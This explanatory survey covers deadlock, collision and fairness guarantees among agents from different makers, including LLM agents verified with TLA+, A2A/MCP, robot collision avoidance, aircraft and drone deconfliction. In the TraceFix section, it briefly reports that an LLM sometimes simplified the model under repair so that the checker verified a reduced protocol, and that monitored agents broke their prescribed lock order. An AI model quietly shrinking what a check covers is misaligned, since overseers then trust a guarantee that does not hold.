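### TraceFix

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, have an LLM write each agent's part directly, and use a model checker to find the deadlocks that result. The process has five stages:

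1. Claude Opus 4.6 reads a task description in plain English and lists the agents, the shared resources, the channels between agents and the messages each channel may carry.
2. It writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation that resembles ordinary program code. Where an agent will later have a choice, such as approving a draft or sending it back, it writes down both options.
3. A translator converts the PlusCal into TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and transitions. The model checker TLC then searches every order of events and every choice, normally with at most three messages waiting in a channel.
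4. If TLC finds a fault, the LLM receives the counterexample and revises the steps, and TLC searches again.
5. Once TLC finds no more faults, each agent receives its own steps as part of its prompt, and a monitor checks its messages and lock requests while it runs.

TLC looks for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks still held or messages still unread when everybody has finished.

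The benchmark has 48 tasks, consisting of an easy, a medium and a hard version of each of 16 scenarios, including software development, drug discovery and the dining philosophers. Thirty of the 48 protocols (62.5 per cent) passed at the first attempt, and the rest passed after one to four repairs. First-attempt passes fell from 14 of the 16 easy tasks to 4 of the 16 hard ones. The final check took less than a minute for every task.

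All nine tasks that used locks without messages passed at the first attempt, including a ring of seven dining philosophers, because the LLM already knew to take locks in a fixed order. Of the 29 repairs, all to protocols with messages, 20 dealt with deadlocks, often caused by an agent that stopped too early. In one task, seven agents write a survey paper, and a data analyst prepares figures for four researchers. The first version of the analyst stopped after serving each researcher once. TLC found a run of 97 steps in which a reviewer sends one paper back and its author asks for new figures after the analyst has stopped. The author then waits for the analyst, the reviewer for the author, and the editor for the reviewer. After two repairs, TLC searched 7.7 million states and found no faults.

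That chain of waits ended at an agent that had left, so it was not a circular wait, and numbering the resources could not have prevented it.

#### What happened when the agents ran

Xia and colleagues then ran the agents on all 48 tasks in four ways, with two models, three levels of injected faults and three repetitions, for a total of 3,456 runs. The table shows the results for the stronger model, gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs in each row.

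| How the agents coordinated | Objectives met, on average | Runs with all objectives met | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol in the prompt, with the monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Verified protocol in the prompt only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator handles all locks and messages | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A chat room, without locks or channels | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

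With the weaker gpt-5-nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points for agents with the monitor or the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points for the others. Xia and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the verified protocol. But the prompt-only agents also had prompts derived from the protocol, so enforcement probably explains more of the smaller drop than verification does.

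A separate experiment tested the effect of verification itself. For each of 15 tasks, it ran one protocol that had passed TLC's check and one that had failed it, both with the monitor. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 31.1 per cent of runs with the failed protocols and 14.1 per cent with the verified ones. With 270 runs split evenly, those rates amount to 42 and 19 runs. The average share of objectives met was 72.6 per cent with the failed protocols and 82.1 per cent with the verified ones.

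One pair of protocols shows how easily tests can miss a fault. In the failed version, a developer agent locks the code repository and then requests the build server, while a testing agent takes the same two locks in the opposite order. This is the simplest possible circular wait, but none of the nine runs with this protocol ended in deadlock or livelock. With two injected faults, the failed version met 70.8 per cent of objectives, compared with 100 per cent for the repaired version.

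#### Why some deadlocks remain

TLC checks the full sequence of steps, but the monitor checks only that an agent uses channels, message labels and locks that the protocol assigns to it. If the protocol requires an agent to take lock 1 before lock 2 and the agent takes them in the reverse order, the monitor allows it. According to Xia and colleagues, such departures caused the deadlocks that remained in 8.8 per cent of monitored runs. They suggest tracking each agent's position in its program. A server that refuses lock requests made in the wrong order would be enough for locks alone, but it would not address the waits for messages, which caused most of the problems at the design stage.

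TLC also checked only safety properties, so even agents that follow a verified protocol exactly may livelock or starve. Xia and colleagues left out liveness on purpose, because a reviewer may legitimately reject a draft any number of times, and requiring every run to end would rule out sensible protocols. A limit on the number of rounds, like the one in ZipperGen's medical example, would let many such protocols meet that requirement.

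Repair can also reduce what the guarantee covers. When a search took too long, the LLM sometimes simplified the retries and branches in the model, and TLC then verified a protocol that omitted parts of the original task. The limit on waiting messages seems to matter less. Xia and colleagues repeated the check with limits of five and seven on five hard tasks with many channels. Four passed every time, and the fifth timed out even with a limit of three.

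The mediator shows that stricter enforcement is possible. Only 4.5 per cent of its runs ended in deadlock or livelock, but fewer than half met all their objectives, because it had no way to adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. ZipperGen may have a similar weakness. Ordinary code decides the order of steps and calls the LLM only for individual actions, so the agents can't take steps in the wrong order, but they also can't adapt to events the description didn't allow for. Bollig and colleagues report no comparable runs, so it is hard to say how much this would matter.

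### Protocols without a fixed order of steps

ZipperGen and TraceFix prescribe each agent's steps, which is a lot to ask of makers who have already built their agents. Information protocols require less of them. The best-known language for these protocols is the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL), which Munindar Singh introduced in 2011 and has since developed with Amit Chopra and others.

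A BSPL protocol lists the roles, the messages and the information in each message, but no order of steps. It marks each piece of information in a message as "in", "out" or "nil". The sender must already know an "in" value from earlier messages. It sets an "out" value by sending the message, which it may do only if it doesn't know the value yet. The sender must not know a "nil" value and doesn't set it. A key, such as a request number, shows which messages belong together.

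A robot might book a loading bay with four messages:

- Request, from the robot to the bay: out request number, out duration.
- Offer, from the bay to the robot: in request number, in duration, out time slot.
- Accept, from the robot to the bay: in request number, in time slot, out decision.
- Decline, from the robot to the bay: in request number, in time slot, out decision.

The order in which agents send messages follows from what each one knows. The bay can't make an offer before the request arrives, because it doesn't yet know the duration. The robot can't both accept and decline, because both messages set the decision, which the robot may set only once per request. Messages can also arrive in any order without causing confusion, whereas ZipperGen needs channels that preserve the order.

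In this setting, a deadlock occurs when agents are each waiting for information from one another before they can send their own messages. Suppose the bay demanded a deposit number before making an offer, and the robot could create a deposit number only once it knew the time slot. Neither could ever send its message. A tool can find such deadlocks from the protocol alone, and can also check that no two agents can set the same value.

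BSPL fits private policies better than the other methods do. The protocol defines which messages an agent may send at any moment, and the agent's policy determines whether it sends one and with what values. A monitor can check a message by comparing it with what its sender has sent and received so far. But BSPL doesn't require agents to send anything. A bay that never answers a request hasn't broken the protocol, so guaranteeing that every robot gets an answer still requires a promise from the bay's maker. BSPL also can't detect when an agent is waiting for something outside the messages, such as a lock or a stretch of road.

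### What A2A and MCP specify

Most LLM agents from different companies will probably communicate through general standards instead of protocols written for one task. Agent2Agent (A2A) covers how one agent delegates work to another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers how an agent uses tools and data. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations now support it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*.

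The current version of A2A is 1.0, which its maintainers froze on 12 March 2026, as Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, reports. A connector that the software company MuleSoft updated on 2 November still targets it, according to MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026). A2A standardises four things:

- An agent card is a file at a fixed web address that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it.
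- A task is a unit of work with an identification number and a state. The main states are submitted, working, completed, failed, cancelled and rejected, and two more mean that the agent needs further input or authorisation.
- A message contains text, files or structured data.
- An artifact is what the task produces.

Everything else about the agent stays hidden, including its tools, memory and plans. A2A therefore assumes that policies are private, but it has no equivalent of the global description, and its rules for sending messages and managing tasks allow circular waits. Suppose a travel agent from one company asks a budget agent from another to approve a trip. The budget agent asks for a final price, but the travel agent won't give one until the trip is approved. Every message is valid, yet both tasks stay in the "working" state forever.

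A2A's default setting can make things worse, because a client that sends a message normally waits until the task ends or needs input. Suppose the budget agent only wants to know the date of the trip. The travel agent could tell it, but if it handles one thing at a time, it can't answer while it waits for its own request to return. Developers can avoid this by setting the option "returnImmediately". (Elsewhere, A2A's specification requires the same operation to return immediately, so two makers could reasonably build it differently.) But the option doesn't help with the final price, because there the tasks themselves depend on each other.

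A2A does offer partial remedies. If the budget agent marks its task as needing input instead of opening a new one, the travel agent's request returns, and the travel agent at least finds out what the budget agent is waiting for. A client can also ask to cancel a task, but the specification doesn't guarantee that the other agent will comply, so a client can't rely on cancellation to force the release that would break a deadlock.

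The makers could also give every agent a rank and let agents delegate only to agents of higher rank, which is the numbering rule applied to agents instead of resources. The same proof shows that no circle of delegated tasks can form. A2A would technically support this, because an agent can require an extension and must refuse clients that don't declare support for it. But an agent could declare support and still break the rule, and somebody would have to assign the ranks. In the example, the travel agent and the budget agent each ask the other for something, so one of them would have to stop.

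Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, find a similar gap in bargaining. A2A and MCP specify how messages travel and how agents find each other, but neither guarantees that a negotiation will reach an efficient result. They address this with a layer that checks each message against the rules of a bargaining protocol before delivering it. The same layer could, in principle, enforce a BSPL protocol or a ranking.

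The newest version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, abolished sessions, so each request is now self-contained (Model Context Protocol, 2026 release notes). If a tool needs more information partway through, the server replies that it needs input, and the client resends the original request with the answers attached. The server no longer keeps a connection open while it waits. This removes one kind of waiting between client and server, but it does not prevent deadlock between two agents that each hold a file the other wants.

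An MCP server would suit the role of the lock server described earlier, because every request for its files passes through it and it needs no access to any agent's policy. The new version makes this slightly harder to build. A server that keeps state between requests now issues a handle, a piece of text that the LLM has to pass back each time. If the LLM loses the handle for a lock, the server can't rely on the end of a session to release it, so locks need an expiry time. The server also has to identify which requests come from the same agent. The client information in the release notes' example contains only an application's name and version, which would be identical for two copies of the same agent, so the server would have to rely on separate logins.

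## Avoiding collisions between vehicles from different makers

Vehicles on an open road have to leave one another room by choosing their own speed and direction, because nothing controls access to the road the way a lock server can deny an agent access to a file. Each maker therefore has to assume something about how the other vehicles will move.

Every pair of vehicles must satisfy ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ > D at every moment, where pᵢ and pⱼ are their positions and D is the distance between their centres at which they would touch. A verifier can't prove this step by step as it stands, because two cars with a 5-metre gap that close at 20 metres per second satisfy the condition now but crash a quarter of a second later. A usable invariant has to take speed into account, so that vehicles that satisfy it now can still satisfy it a moment later. Three well-known methods do this, and they differ considerably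 in what they require of the other vehicle.

### Each robot makes half the correction

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which Jur van den Berg and colleagues published in 2011, treats robots as discs that can change velocity instantly. It works with the relative velocity v_A − v_B, which is how robot A moves as seen from robot B. The relative velocities that would lead to a collision within a chosen time, say ten seconds, form the "velocity obstacle". Several times a second, each robot does the following:

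1. Measure the other robot's position, velocity and size, and work out the velocity obstacle.
2. If the current relative velocity lies inside the obstacle, find the smallest change u that would bring it to the edge, and the direction n that points straight out of the obstacle there.
3. Take responsibility for half of that change. Robot A may choose any velocity v with (v − (v_A + u/2)) · n ≥ 0, and robot B any velocity v with (v − (v_B − u/2)) · n ≤ 0.
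4. Among the permitted velocities, choose the one closest to the velocity the robot would otherwise have taken.

Subtracting robot B's condition from robot A's shows that the relative velocity changes by at least the full length of u in direction n. Because the obstacle is convex, this change takes the relative velocity out of the obstacle.

Each robot makes only half the correction because if both made the whole correction, both would then find the way clear and swerve back. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022) note in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* that the original velocity-obstacle method was prone to this oscillation.

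Suppose two robots with a radius of half a metre drive straight at each other at 1 metre per second, with their centres 10 metres apart. The smallest change in relative velocity that avoids a collision is 0.2 metres per second, almost all of it sideways. Each robot makes half of this change, moving aside at about 0.1 metres per second, and they just clear each other. Passing on either side takes an equally large change, so the makers also have to agree on a side. If robot A veers to its own left and robot B to its own right, both drift towards the same side of the street and stay on a collision course.

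If robot B ignores the rule and drives straight on, robot A's first half-correction would leave their centres half a metre apart at the closest point, but they need to be a full metre apart. Robot A then recalculates repeatedly, making up half the remaining shortfall each time, so it ends up making nearly the whole correction itself. ORCA gives no guarantee if robot B keeps turning towards robot A, or in a dense crowd, where a robot may have no velocity that satisfies ORCA's conditions for all its neighbours at once.

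Otherwise, ORCA works fairly well when makers keep their policies private. A robot's destination and route planner can stay secret because other robots need only what they can observe about it. But every maker has to install the same avoidance rule.

### Keeping the margin from shrinking too fast

A control barrier function measures how far the vehicles are from danger, and the method limits how fast this number may fall. Grover and colleagues use h = d² − D_s², where d is the distance between two robots' centres and D_s is a safety margin. They then require

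dh/dt ≥ −γh

for some positive constant γ. The closer the robots get, the more slowly h may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. It follows that h at time t is at least h(0)·e^(−γt), so robots that start outside the margin never enter it.

Neither robot controls h alone, so they split the constraint equally, and each may approach the other at no more than γh/(4d). Each robot then runs a small optimisation program to find the permitted velocity closest to the one its planner produced. With a margin of 1 metre and γ equal to 1 per second, each robot may approach at up to 0.67 metres per second when they are 3 metres apart, 0.38 at 2 metres, and 0.05 at 1.1 metres.

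If robot B ignores the constraint and keeps coming at 1 metre per second, robot A stops approaching when their centres are 1 metre apart and then backs away. Each robot has a radius of 0.4 metres, so they touch when their centres are 0.8 metres apart. Robot A's half of the constraint requires it to retreat at only 0.11 metres per second even at the moment of contact, so robot B hits it. A cautious maker could have its robot take on the whole constraint, using robot B's measured velocity. Robot A would then retreat as fast as robot B advanced, which works until it reaches a wall or meets a faster robot.

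In *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026), each robot in a pair takes a share, between 0 and 1, of the collision-avoidance constraint. The shares need not be equal, but they must add up to one. If two makers each set their own robot's share at 0.3 and expect the other robot to cover the rest, neither robot covers the remaining 0.4.

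Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, worked out how much robots of different kinds need to know about one another. Their margin depends on how hard both robots can brake:

d − v²/(2(α_A + α_B)) ≥ D_s

Here v is the speed at which the robots close on each other, and α_A and α_B are their maximum accelerations. In the experiment, three small Khepera robots could brake at 2 metres per second squared and a larger Magellan at 0.5. At a closing speed of 1 metre per second, a Khepera and the Magellan need 0.2 metres to stop if both brake, but 1 metre if only the Magellan does. So the formula leaves far too little room when the more agile robot doesn't brake.

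However, makers can keep their parameters private. Wang and colleagues proved that two robots remain safe even if their makers choose different values of γ. In simulations, a robot with a larger γ pushed ahead and one with a smaller γ gave way. A robot doesn't need to know the other's braking ability either. It can start from a low estimate and raise it when it sees the other accelerate harder, and the guarantee holds as long as the estimate never exceeds the true value. When the four real robots had to swap places across a rectangle, the Kheperas turned aside and the Magellan kept going. These results assume that every robot obeys a constraint of the same form.

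### A following distance for cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of driving rules mentioned earlier, asks less of the other vehicle, at least on a single lane. The rear car has to stay far enough back to stop in time even if the front car suddenly brakes hard. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* gives the minimum distance as

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

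or zero if this comes out negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it may still be accelerating at up to a, and it then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at b_max at most.

Take two cars that both drive at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared:

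- During its response time, the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
- It then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 metres to stop.
- The front car stops within 20²/16 = 25 metres.
- The minimum distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

When the gap falls below this minimum, the rear car must brake, and if it stops, it must not start again until the gap is large enough. The proof uses induction over these braking episodes. Each episode begins with just enough room to stop, so it ends without a crash, and the next episode also begins with just enough room.

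The front car can follow any policy, provided it never reverses and never brakes harder than b_max. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres, which leaves the rear car 5 metres too little room to stop, and the rear car hits it at about 6 metres per second. The rear car can't tell how hard the other maker's car can brake. It could protect itself by assuming that the front car can stop instantly, but that would raise the minimum distance to 65.4 metres and congest traffic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* therefore argues that regulators should set these numbers.

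If only the front car follows RSS, it can still be hit from behind, and the rules then settle only who was responsible.

RSS also works with many cars at once. A car calculates the maximum acceleration the rules allow it with respect to each of the others, then keeps to the lowest of these limits, which satisfies them all. This works only because the rules don't make a car responsible for speeding up when another approaches fast from behind. If they did, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* notes that the prescribed responses can make the ride less comfortable and use more fuel.

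When two cars meet head-on in one lane, both must brake to avoid a crash, so the minimum distance between them is the sum of their stopping distances. The car on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder. For example, if both drive at 5 metres per second, and the car on the wrong side must brake at 4 metres per second squared and the other at 3, the minimum distance is 16 metres.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified both the following rule and the head-on rule. It models the two situations separately because it assumes that a car must stop completely before changing direction.

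### Safe but stuck

A moving vehicle can still hit a stopped one, but vehicles cannot collide if they have all stopped. Every method above therefore falls back on slowing the vehicles down, and sometimes they never start moving again.

In the earlier example of two robots 3 metres apart with a margin of 1 metre, suppose each robot's goal is somewhere behind the other robot. Both follow the constraint exactly, and h falls from 8 as fast as the constraint allows. After five seconds they are 1.03 metres apart and moving forward at about a centimetre per second. They never collide, but they also never reach their goals.

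Grover and colleagues proved that this always happens when the two robots and their goals lie on one straight line and each goal is beyond the other robot. In the proof, both robots first drive normally because neither constraint affects them yet, then one has to slow down, and finally both do. Throughout, each robot's planner commands only movement along the line, and the constraint only reduces that movement. Neither robot therefore moves sideways, even though there is plenty of room.

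Three robots freeze in the same way when they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and each heads for the opposite side. When Grover and colleagues tried the method on three real Khepera robots, a person had to separate them.

Mixing robots from different makers doesn't prevent deadlock here, unlike mixing left-first and right-first agents in the ring of philosophers. The two-robot proof holds however strongly each robot's controller pulls it towards its goal, so two robots with different strengths of pull freeze just as two identical ones do.

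The problem is worse for cars on a narrow street, because they have no room to move sideways. Under the RSS formula, with the numbers used above, two stationary cars facing each other may creep forward until they are about 0.8 metres apart, but no closer. The distance rule does not require either car to reverse. This closely resembles the Austin standoff, though nobody outside the companies knows which rules those cars follow.

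Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Small random pushes can get robots out of a deadlock. Grover and colleagues point out that nothing stops the robots from falling back into it.
- A robot can watch for signs of deadlock and change its behaviour only then. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) builds such an indicator into the controller.
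- Robots can plan new routes. In a method that Jäger and Nebel published in 2001, deadlocked robots keep planning alternatives until one of them works.
- Some robots can have priority over others, which breaks the symmetry directly.

Grover and colleagues also designed a decentralised procedure, proved that it gets robots out of deadlock safely, and tested it on real robots.

Priority rules give the clearest guarantee against deadlock. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) studies robots whose corridors cross in a conflict zone that only one may occupy at a time. A table of numbers sets how strongly each robot should yield to each of the others. The paper proves that the robots can't all stop permanently before the zone if one robot has precedence over every other and each robot's own planner calls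 for movement whenever all of them are standing still.

In the simulations with two robots, swapping the numbers swapped the order of crossing. The order also changed when the robot with precedence broke down 10 metres before the centre, and the other robot went first. If the robot with precedence broke down inside the zone, the other stopped at the edge, where it would presumably wait until somebody removed the broken robot.

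Rostomyan and colleagues' approach is hard to transfer to robots from separate makers. They assume identical robots and a central controller that knows every robot's position and speed and computes every acceleration. Competing companies would need someone to run that controller and someone to decide whose robots take precedence.

### Aircraft that choose opposite manoeuvres

A common standard solved a version of this problem for airliners decades ago. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a cockpit device, queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon the aircraft will meet. If that time falls below a threshold, typically 15 to 35 seconds, TCAS gives the pilots an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

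Two aircraft avoiding each other must not both climb or both descend. When one device selects a climb, it sends the other aircraft a message that rules out passing above, so the other device selects a descent. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. Because transponder addresses are unique and every manufacturer builds in the same rule, exactly one aircraft reverses.

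An ordinary instruction is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. If two aircraft at the same height follow opposite instructions for 20 seconds, they end up 1,000 feet apart, but if both descend at that rate, they remain level with each other.

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany after both descended. TCAS had told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to climb and the crew of a Boeing cargo plane to descend, but an air traffic controller told the Tupolev to descend, and its crew obeyed the controller. All 71 people on board died. TCAS had coordinated its instructions correctly, but one crew didn't follow them. A later version of TCAS got better at reversing its instruction to one aircraft when the other does the opposite of what TCAS told it to do.

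TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), looks up its instructions in a large table that a computer calculated from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. Such a table is hard to check by reading.

In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues published a formal analysis of ACAS X. They analyzed each possible instruction separately rather than trying to prove the whole table correct. For each one, they worked out the positions and speeds from which following it keeps the aircraft out of a danger zone extending 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically around the other aircraft. They proved these regions safe with a theorem prover, then compared them with the table in the version of ACAS X at the time. In some situations, the table gave an instruction outside the region where they had proved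 it safe.

The proof assumes that the other aircraft holds its course and speed, that the pilot responds within a known time and with at least a given acceleration, and that the measurements are exact. So it covers encounters with an aircraft that doesn't manoeuvre, which is useful because many aircraft have no compatible equipment, but not with one that manoeuvres in the wrong direction, as the Tupolev did.

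Most of the evidence for ACAS X comes from simulation. Evans, Egorov and colleagues mention in *Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction* that simulations sped up the certification of ACAS X and of a variant for small drones.

### Drones that share their plans

TCAS acts in the last seconds before a collision, while drone companies have a system that acts before take-off. The drone system comes closer than anything else in this section to a working guarantee among competitors with private policies. The standards organisation ASTM set out the rules in *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), known as F3548-21. A UAS is an unmanned aircraft system, or drone. Industry and several governments worked on the standard for four years, according to ASTM's *New Standard Will Help Satisfy Traffic Management Requirements for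 Drones*.

Each drone operator uses a service provider, which may be its own software or another company's. Where regulators don't allow planned flights to overlap, planning works like this:

1. The provider describes the flight as a series of blocks of airspace, each with an earliest entry time and a latest exit time.
2. It looks in a shared directory to find out which other providers have flights nearby. The directory holds only approximate locations and contact details.
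3. It obtains the exact blocks from those providers and compares them with its own. Two flights conflict if any of their blocks share a point in space and overlap in time.
4. If there is no conflict, the flight counts as accepted and the other providers have to plan around it. Otherwise, the provider has to find a different plan or leave the drone on the ground.

Between flights of equal priority, the one planned first keeps its airspace, which raises questions of fairness that the standard leaves open.

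The standard covers only conflict detection, and ASTM deliberately let each provider choose how to find a conflict-free route. Other operators don't need to know how a drone flies either. An operator with precise navigation can reserve narrow blocks and one with poor navigation needs wide ones, but the others see only the blocks. Each flight plan is in effect a contract in which the operator promises where the drone will be and when.

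Reserving the whole flight at once also prevents deadlock at the planning stage. A drone waiting for a plan holds no airspace, so the "hold and wait" condition for deadlock fails. Every reservation also expires, so no plan blocks the others forever. A drone could still wait a long time for a plan, and one that overstays its reservation still physically blocks the airspace.

During the flight, the provider or the operator checks whether the drone is inside its blocks. If it strays, the flight becomes "nonconforming", and the provider has to publish extra blocks that cover where the drone may go and notify the other providers nearby, who may then also ask for its position. The flight returns to normal if the drone gets back into a plan without conflicts, but if the drone stays outside too long, the flight becomes "contingent" and can only end. Providers also track how well each operator keeps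 to its plans, since an operator that strays constantly is probably reserving blocks that are too small.

ASTM estimates that checking flight plans in advance makes mid-air collisions 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending mostly on how often flights go wrong and how many operators take part. The standard doesn't cover last-second avoidance, drones that don't participate, or most conflicts with crewed aircraft.

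#### A test with several providers

NASA tried an earlier version of this system at sites in Nevada and Texas, with real and simulated drones and several providers. *Strategic Deconfliction Performance* (Rios, Homola and colleagues, 2020) analysed 327 ordinary flights. In this version, operators could agree to let their plans overlap and keep their drones apart by other means, and they did so for 208 pairs of flights. Another eight pairs, all simulated, overlapped without agreement.

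In seven of the eight cases, a single provider managed both flights. Rios and colleagues suspect that some providers checked new plans against other providers' flights but forgot to check them against their own. The tests that providers had to pass before taking part typically covered conflicts with other providers. So the interface between companies worked better than the companies' own software. The three Waymos in San Francisco likewise got stuck without a competitor's vehicle being involved.

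In another case, one breach caused a second. A drone took off with a plan that crossed a second drone's airspace, apparently after the second drone's provider had refused to allow it. Then an emergency closure of the area took effect with only a couple of minutes' notice. The second drone, which had done nothing wrong, could leave only by descending through the first drone's reserved airspace, so it had to break the rules too.

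#### How much the safety depends on taking part

Evans and colleagues, from Airbus and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, simulated drone traffic with and without advance planning. Their planner resolved every conflict by delaying the later flight's departure. They simulated simple out-and-back flights over a 25 by 25 kilometre square, and a more realistic mix of parcel deliveries, inspections and other flights over a 5 by 5 kilometre square in Denver. No drone could detect or avoid another in the air, so any benefit came from planning alone.

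With every flight taking part, planning prevented about 99 per cent of collisions in both settings. The three factors that they varied had very different effects:

- Conformance hardly mattered. Collision rates were similar whether drones kept to their reserved airspace at a rate of 95 per cent or 99 per cent.
- Density raised the number of collisions with and without planning, but planning prevented the same proportion at every density they tried, from 100 flights an hour to several hundred.
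- Participation mattered a great deal. When only 75 per cent of flights took part, the benefit fell by 25 per cent in simple traffic and by 41 per cent in the Denver traffic.

Partial participation increases collisions by more than the loss of benefit suggests. A benefit of 99 per cent leaves 1 per cent of the collisions, but cutting that benefit by a quarter leaves about 26 per cent, and cutting it by 41 per cent leaves about 42 per cent. The Denver figure is roughly what we would expect, because if three quarters of flights take part at random, both drones take part in only 56 per cent of encounters.

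The 99 per cent figure is an estimate. Collisions were too rare to count directly, so Evans and colleagues counted how often two drones came within 42.5 metres of each other and multiplied by 0.176, a ratio they had measured in traffic without planning. That ratio may differ when planning has removed most of the direct encounters. The drones also strayed from their plans only because of random navigation errors. Acubed's *Strategic Deconfliction Increases Operational Safety in Simulation*, a summary from the Airbus unit involved, lists weather and restricted airspace as matters still to study. Both could push many drones off their plans at the same time, so the finding that conformance hardly matters probably wouldn't hold in a thunderstorm.

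#### Testing providers and making them take part

InterUSS, an open-source project under the Linux Foundation, maintains software for the shared directory and a set of automated tests for providers. A typical test sends one provider a request to plan a flight, sends a second provider a request for a flight that crosses it, and checks that the second provider refuses. The tests also check that each provider shares its flights correctly with the others. This is conformance testing, so it has the limits described earlier, but no company has to reveal its planner.

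Governments decide whether everyone has to take part. Under European Union rules that have applied since January 2023, countries can designate airspace as U-space. Drone operators there need a flight authorisation from a certified provider, which has to check the flight against those already authorised. In uncontrolled U-space, crewed aircraft also have to make themselves electronically visible. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed two linked sets of rules in August 2025. Part 108 would cover drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Under Part 146, the FAA would certify the companies that provide those operators with services such as advance planning.

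In July 2024, the FAA authorised two competing delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to fly drones beyond their operators' sight in the same airspace around Dallas. The companies keep their drones apart by exchanging planned routes.

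## Sharing resources fairly

A group of agents that never deadlock or collide can still leave one member at a disadvantage. The drone standard lets the flight planned first keep its airspace, so an operator that plans late may wait much longer than its competitors even if everybody follows the rules. Whether that is unfair depends on which of three different requirements engineers mean by "fair".

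### Three meanings of fairness

The weakest requirement concerns the scheduler, the part of a system that decides which agent moves next. A fair scheduler never ignores a ready agent forever, but "ready" can mean continuously ready or repeatedly ready. In the ring of philosophers, agent 2 starved because agent 3 kept picking up resource 3 first, so agent 2 was repeatedly ready to take it but never continuously. A weakly fair scheduler only has to serve agents that stay ready, so it can let agent 2 starve. A strongly fair scheduler has to serve any agent that keeps becoming ready, so agent 2 would eventually get the resource, though strong fairness sets no limit on the wait.

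A bounded wait is stricter because it limits how long each agent can wait. For the two delivery robots that share a loading bay, the limits are 24 seconds for robot A and 64 seconds for robot B.

The third requirement is an even or proportionate division. If both robots always want to return to the bay, they take turns, so each makes half the visits. But robot A stays for up to 60 seconds and robot B for up to 20, so robot A may have the bay for three quarters of the time it is in use. That division of time is uneven, but it is proportionate if robot A carries three times as much freight. The makers have to agree on what they are dividing before anyone can check whether the division is fair.

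### Measuring a division

An allocation is max-min fair if no agent's share can grow without shrinking another share that is no larger. It is found by raising all shares at the same rate, stopping each agent's share once it has all it wants, and continuing with the others until the resource runs out. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a conference talk by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, gives the example of three users who share a processor, one of whom wants only 20 per cent of it. All three shares rise to 20 per cent, that user's share stops there, and the other two rise to 40 per cent each. A weighted version raises the shares at different rates, so a user with weight 2 gets twice as much as one with weight 1.

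Jain's index summarises how even the shares x₁ to xₙ are in a single number:

J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n · (x₁² + … + xₙ²))

Jain's fairness index is 1 if all shares are equal and 1/n if one of n agents gets everything. For shares of 20, 40 and 40 per cent, it is 100² / (3 × 3,600), or about 0.93. A higher index is not always an improvement. Changing the shares to 20, 20 and 20 per cent would raise it to 1, but would leave 40 per cent of the processor idle and give no agent a larger share.

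### Why fairness is harder to guarantee than deadlock freedom

Freedom from starvation is a liveness property unless it has a time bound, unlike deadlock freedom in a system with known policies. An even division also needs a time window, because at any one moment one robot has the whole loading bay and the others have none. A monitor can check that each robot that keeps asking gets the bay for at least ten minutes in every hour, which is a safety property. A requirement that each robot gets a quarter of the time in the long run is not a safety property, because later visits could always make up for any imbalance so far.

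The other difficulty is that an agent can gain from an unfair division, whereas it rarely gains from a deadlock, since it gets stuck too. Suppose two agents share nine processors, each needs six, and a server divides the processors in proportion to the requests. If both request what they need, each gets 4.5, but if one asks for twelve, it gets six and the other gets three. A verifier who can't see the agents' policies usually can't see their real needs either.

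Max-min fairness removes this gain when there is only one resource. Each of the two agents would get 4.5 processors, and asking for more than six would change nothing.

### Dominant resource fairness

Most agents need several resources at once, in different proportions. Ghodsi and colleagues (2011) proposed dominant resource fairness for this case. An agent's dominant resource is the one for which a single task needs the largest fraction of the total supply. The rule gives every agent the same fraction of its own dominant resource and makes that fraction as large as the supply allows.

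In *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015) work through an example with 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of agent 1's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of agent 2's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte.

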